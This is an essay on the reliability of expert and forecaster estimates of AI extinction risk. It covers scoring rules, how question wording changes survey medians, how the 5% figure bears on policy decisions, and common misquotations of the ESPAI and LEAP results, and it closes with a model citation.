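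Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a good track record can't substitute for an explanation when the events being forecast are rare. They imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of every event. F always reports it, and G does the same but never goes below 1%, so G reports a one-in-a-million risk as 1%. Narayanan and Kapoor calculate that if the true probabilities are spread evenly from 0 to 1 and F and G forecast different events, it would take around a hundred million forecasts to be 95% sure of F outscoring G under one common scoring rule, and around a trillion under another. They conclude that nobody could detect a habit of overestimating rare events.

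The set-up is a big reason those figures are so large. Only one event in a hundred has a true probability below 1%, so G's fault seldom matters, and because F and G forecast different events, its effect is hidden by luck in who got the easier ones. If both forecast the same events, about 100,000 would be enough. An examiner who suspected the fault could use far fewer by asking G only about rare events. If G gave 1% to each of 300 unrelated events and none of them happened, that would be strong evidence of overestimation, since there would be only a 5% chance of seeing none if G were right.

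So people can detect the fault, given enough rare events whose outcomes will be known soon, but they can't check whether someone who forecasts those events well is also good at forecasting extinction from AI. Narayanan and Kapoor also make this point, using the example of a forecaster who predicts elections superbly and then announces that aliens will land within a year. I find this argument more persuasive than the one about the trillion forecasts.

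They also suggest that scoring rules push estimates up, because one common rule gives an infinite penalty to anyone who assigns 0% to something that then happens. That may apply to forecasting tournaments, but it can't explain the ESPAI median, because AI Impacts didn't score anyone.

A product manager at Metaculus, a website that collects forecasts, defended numbers in a reply to the essay, arguing that everyone who talks about policy makes claims about the future, including people who call a risk "negligible". Readers interpret such words very differently. A number at least lets others see what the speaker means, and it can be updated. On Metaculus, the probability that Russia would invade Ukraine before 2023 was 34% in mid-December 2021, 45% in late January and 70% on 11 February, two weeks before the invasion. Newspapers were still publishing confident articles on both sides during this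 time.

This is a good case for asking forecasters about wars, but the Ukraine question was resolved within months, and forecasters could revise their answers daily as troops moved. A researcher who types 5% at the end of a questionnaire gets neither a quick resolution nor the chance to make daily revisions. The reply also doesn't really defend the 5%. It calls the details of how p(doom) forecasts are distributed less important than identifying warning signs and deciding how much risk a policymaker will accept.

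### Five per cent as an input to policy

Even if a government accepted the 5% figure, it couldn't tell from that number what to do, because a policy's value depends on how much it would change the risk. In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, Gowers (2026) discusses a new institute that hopes to bring mathematicians into AI safety. He writes that if they can reduce the probability of extinction by 0.1%, the expected number of lives saved is over eight million.

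That sum multiplies a world population of about 8.2 billion by a cut in risk of 0.1 percentage points, so it doesn't depend on the level of risk. The level matters only when someone asks whether such a cut is achievable. If the risk is 5%, the mathematicians would have to remove a fiftieth of it. At the superforecasters' 0.38%, they would have to remove about a quarter. At the public's 1 in 30 million, removing the whole risk would save about 270 lives in expectation.

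If "0.1%" instead meant a thousandth of the existing risk, and that risk were 5%, the expected number of lives saved would be about 410,000. Any error in the 5% would cause a proportional error in that number.

A policymaker can sometimes avoid the problem by first working out how high the risk would have to be to change the decision. Suppose a safety rule would be worth its cost if the risk were above 0.2%. The rule would then be justified at either 0.38% or 5%, but not at one in a million. The wording effect found among the public is large enough to move an estimate across a threshold like that, while the one found among researchers isn't. That would be a reason to test the 1-in-X format on researchers before relying on their median for such a decision.

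Narayanan and Kapoor have a further objection, which more accurate numbers alone wouldn't answer. A government that restricts what people may do owes them a justification, and a company forbidden to release a model couldn't examine or dispute "the median researcher said 5%". Their example is a limit on open models, which would burden some people much more than others. Grace replies to the general worry about guesswork that policy always rests on guesses, and that rushing a technology is as much of a bet as regulating it. Both points seem right. Even if a guess is unavoidable, the people burdened by the policy can still ask for the reasons behind the guess.

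Both sides want more careful analysis of the risk. Grace thinks the survey makes a case for urgent, dedicated analysis more than for acting on the exact figures. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined to take part in her survey. He told Scientific American, in *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, that he doubted most respondents were doing a careful risk analysis, and he wants funding for people to do one.

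*Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) tries something similar. It scores experiments on AI models for how well they measure what they set out to measure, and combines the scores into a verbal rating of how plausible loss of control is. The rating was weak plausibility, but the paper warns that this reflects immature testing methods and not a low risk, so verbal ratings seem to need caveats as much as percentages do.

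Governments already have an official summary that doesn't depend on a poll. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) lists over a hundred contributors, including Narayanan, Kapoor and Dietterich as well as Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, who are far more worried. Twenty-nine countries, the UN, the OECD and the EU nominated its advisory panel, and its stated task was to synthesise scientific evidence. A report like this should cite a survey median for what researchers believe, not for how large the risk is.

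### How the numbers go astray

After the 2022 ESPAI, people began to repeat that half of AI researchers see at least a 10% chance of extinction from our inability to control AI. The 10% figure was the median for the loss-of-control question alone, and the median for AI advances in general was 5%. The main fault is quoting the higher of the two medians and attributing it to the whole field. The small size of the groups that year is a lesser problem, since AI Impacts chose both groups at random from its respondents.

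One online post reported that a "median 10%" of researchers believed AI would cause extinction, which mistakes the median probability for a share of researchers. After a reader objected, the author changed the claim to say that 48% of respondents gave "a median 10% chance". That is also meaningless, and the 48% came from a different question.

The 2023 question covered both human extinction and "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment", but the headlines left out the second part. According to Scientific American, they were variations on the idea that researchers think there is a 5% chance AI could wipe out humanity. Grace herself warns that literal extinction may account for only a small part of what respondents had in mind.

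The usual error in citing dates is to give the date for only one version of the question. Adamczewski looked at 20 articles that cited the 2023 survey. Only seven gave a date for full automation, which is a small sample. Six of those gave only 2047, the date for machines doing every task (HLMI), and one also gave 2116, the date for every occupation (FAOL).

The people who run a survey can also misdescribe it. In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute reported that the average expert on its LEAP panel saw a 23% chance of "rapid" AI progress by 2030. But it had asked the experts what percentage of the panel would choose "rapid" in 2030 as the best description of events, so the 23% is a predicted share of votes rather than a probability. The institute worded the question this way so that it could score the answers later.

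Suppose an expert thinks that 90% of the panel would choose "rapid" if progress were rapid, and that 20% would choose it even if it weren't. If she believes there is a 23% chance of rapid progress, she should answer 0.23 × 90% + 0.77 × 20%, or about 36%. If she answers 23%, she must believe the chance is only about 4%. After readers pointed out the problem, the institute corrected the text to say that the average expert expected 23% of panellists to choose "rapid". Some respondents had probably misread the question in the same way, and correcting the report doesn't change their answers.

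Individual estimates are just as easy to quote without their conditions. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) records three from AI researchers that circulated in September 2026. Evan Hubinger of Anthropic said more than 10% within a decade. Geoffrey Irving said about 50%, with no deadline in the cited statement. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly said 70% within three years if there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown. Listing all three under "p(doom)" would make them look like answers to the same question, although their time frames and conditions differ.

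Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, prints a column of that kind to attack it, calling such figures a hunch with a percent sign. She quotes Hubinger's "within the next decade" correctly but a few lines later changes it to "by 2030", which shortens his time frame by more than half.

Like the deadline, the meaning of "doom" varies. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) notes that some people mean extinction, while others include the collapse of civilisation or a loss of control over society. The meaning of "catastrophe" varies even more. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of 272 experts, gave more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses as examples of a catastrophic outcome. Its experts gave 18 of 24 risks more than a 10% chance of such an outcome by 2030. The LEAP experts were asked about a catastrophe that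 kills more than a tenth of humanity, and they gave it a 0.08% chance by 2030 if AI progress is slow and 1% if it is rapid. A headline about "experts' odds of an AI catastrophe by 2030" could use either group's figures.

### What to put in the sentence

The American Association for Public Opinion Research expects its members to disclose the exact wording of any question whose results they report, along with any instructions or earlier material that might have influenced the answers. They must also say who was surveyed, how and when. AI Impacts publishes its questions in full, so most of the errors above came later, from people who aren't bound by such a code.

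Adamczewski wants summaries to show how much respondents disagree and to combine versions of a question that ask for the same thing. For full automation, he suggests saying that the median expert thinks it is 20% likely by 2048 and 80% likely by 2103, then giving the range that covers the middle half of experts. He expects readers to remember only one headline result whatever the surveyors do, so he would rather that result combine both versions of the question than have people pick the version they like.

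The first piece of advice is easy to accept. The second has a drawback, because Adamczewski's combined curve reaches 50% in 2073, decades away from either group's answer, and a reader who sees only that date can't tell that the wording mattered. He concedes that a purist might call expert opinion on the subject "undefined or unstable" but thinks useful results require some combining. The case for combining is weaker for the extinction questions, since one version has a deadline and another covers only loss of control. Reporting the versions separately takes only a few more words.

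The sentence "AI experts believe there is a 5% chance that AI will wipe out humanity" would be a poor citation of the 2023 result. It presents a median as a shared belief, leaves disempowerment out of the outcome, and omits the fact that different wording produced a different number.

A better citation would be: "A 2023 survey invited researchers who had published at leading AI venues, and 15% responded. Among the 1,321 who were asked for the probability that AI advances will at some point cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment, the median answer was 5%, and 47% answered 10% or more. The median was 10% among 661 others who were asked about human inability to control AI."
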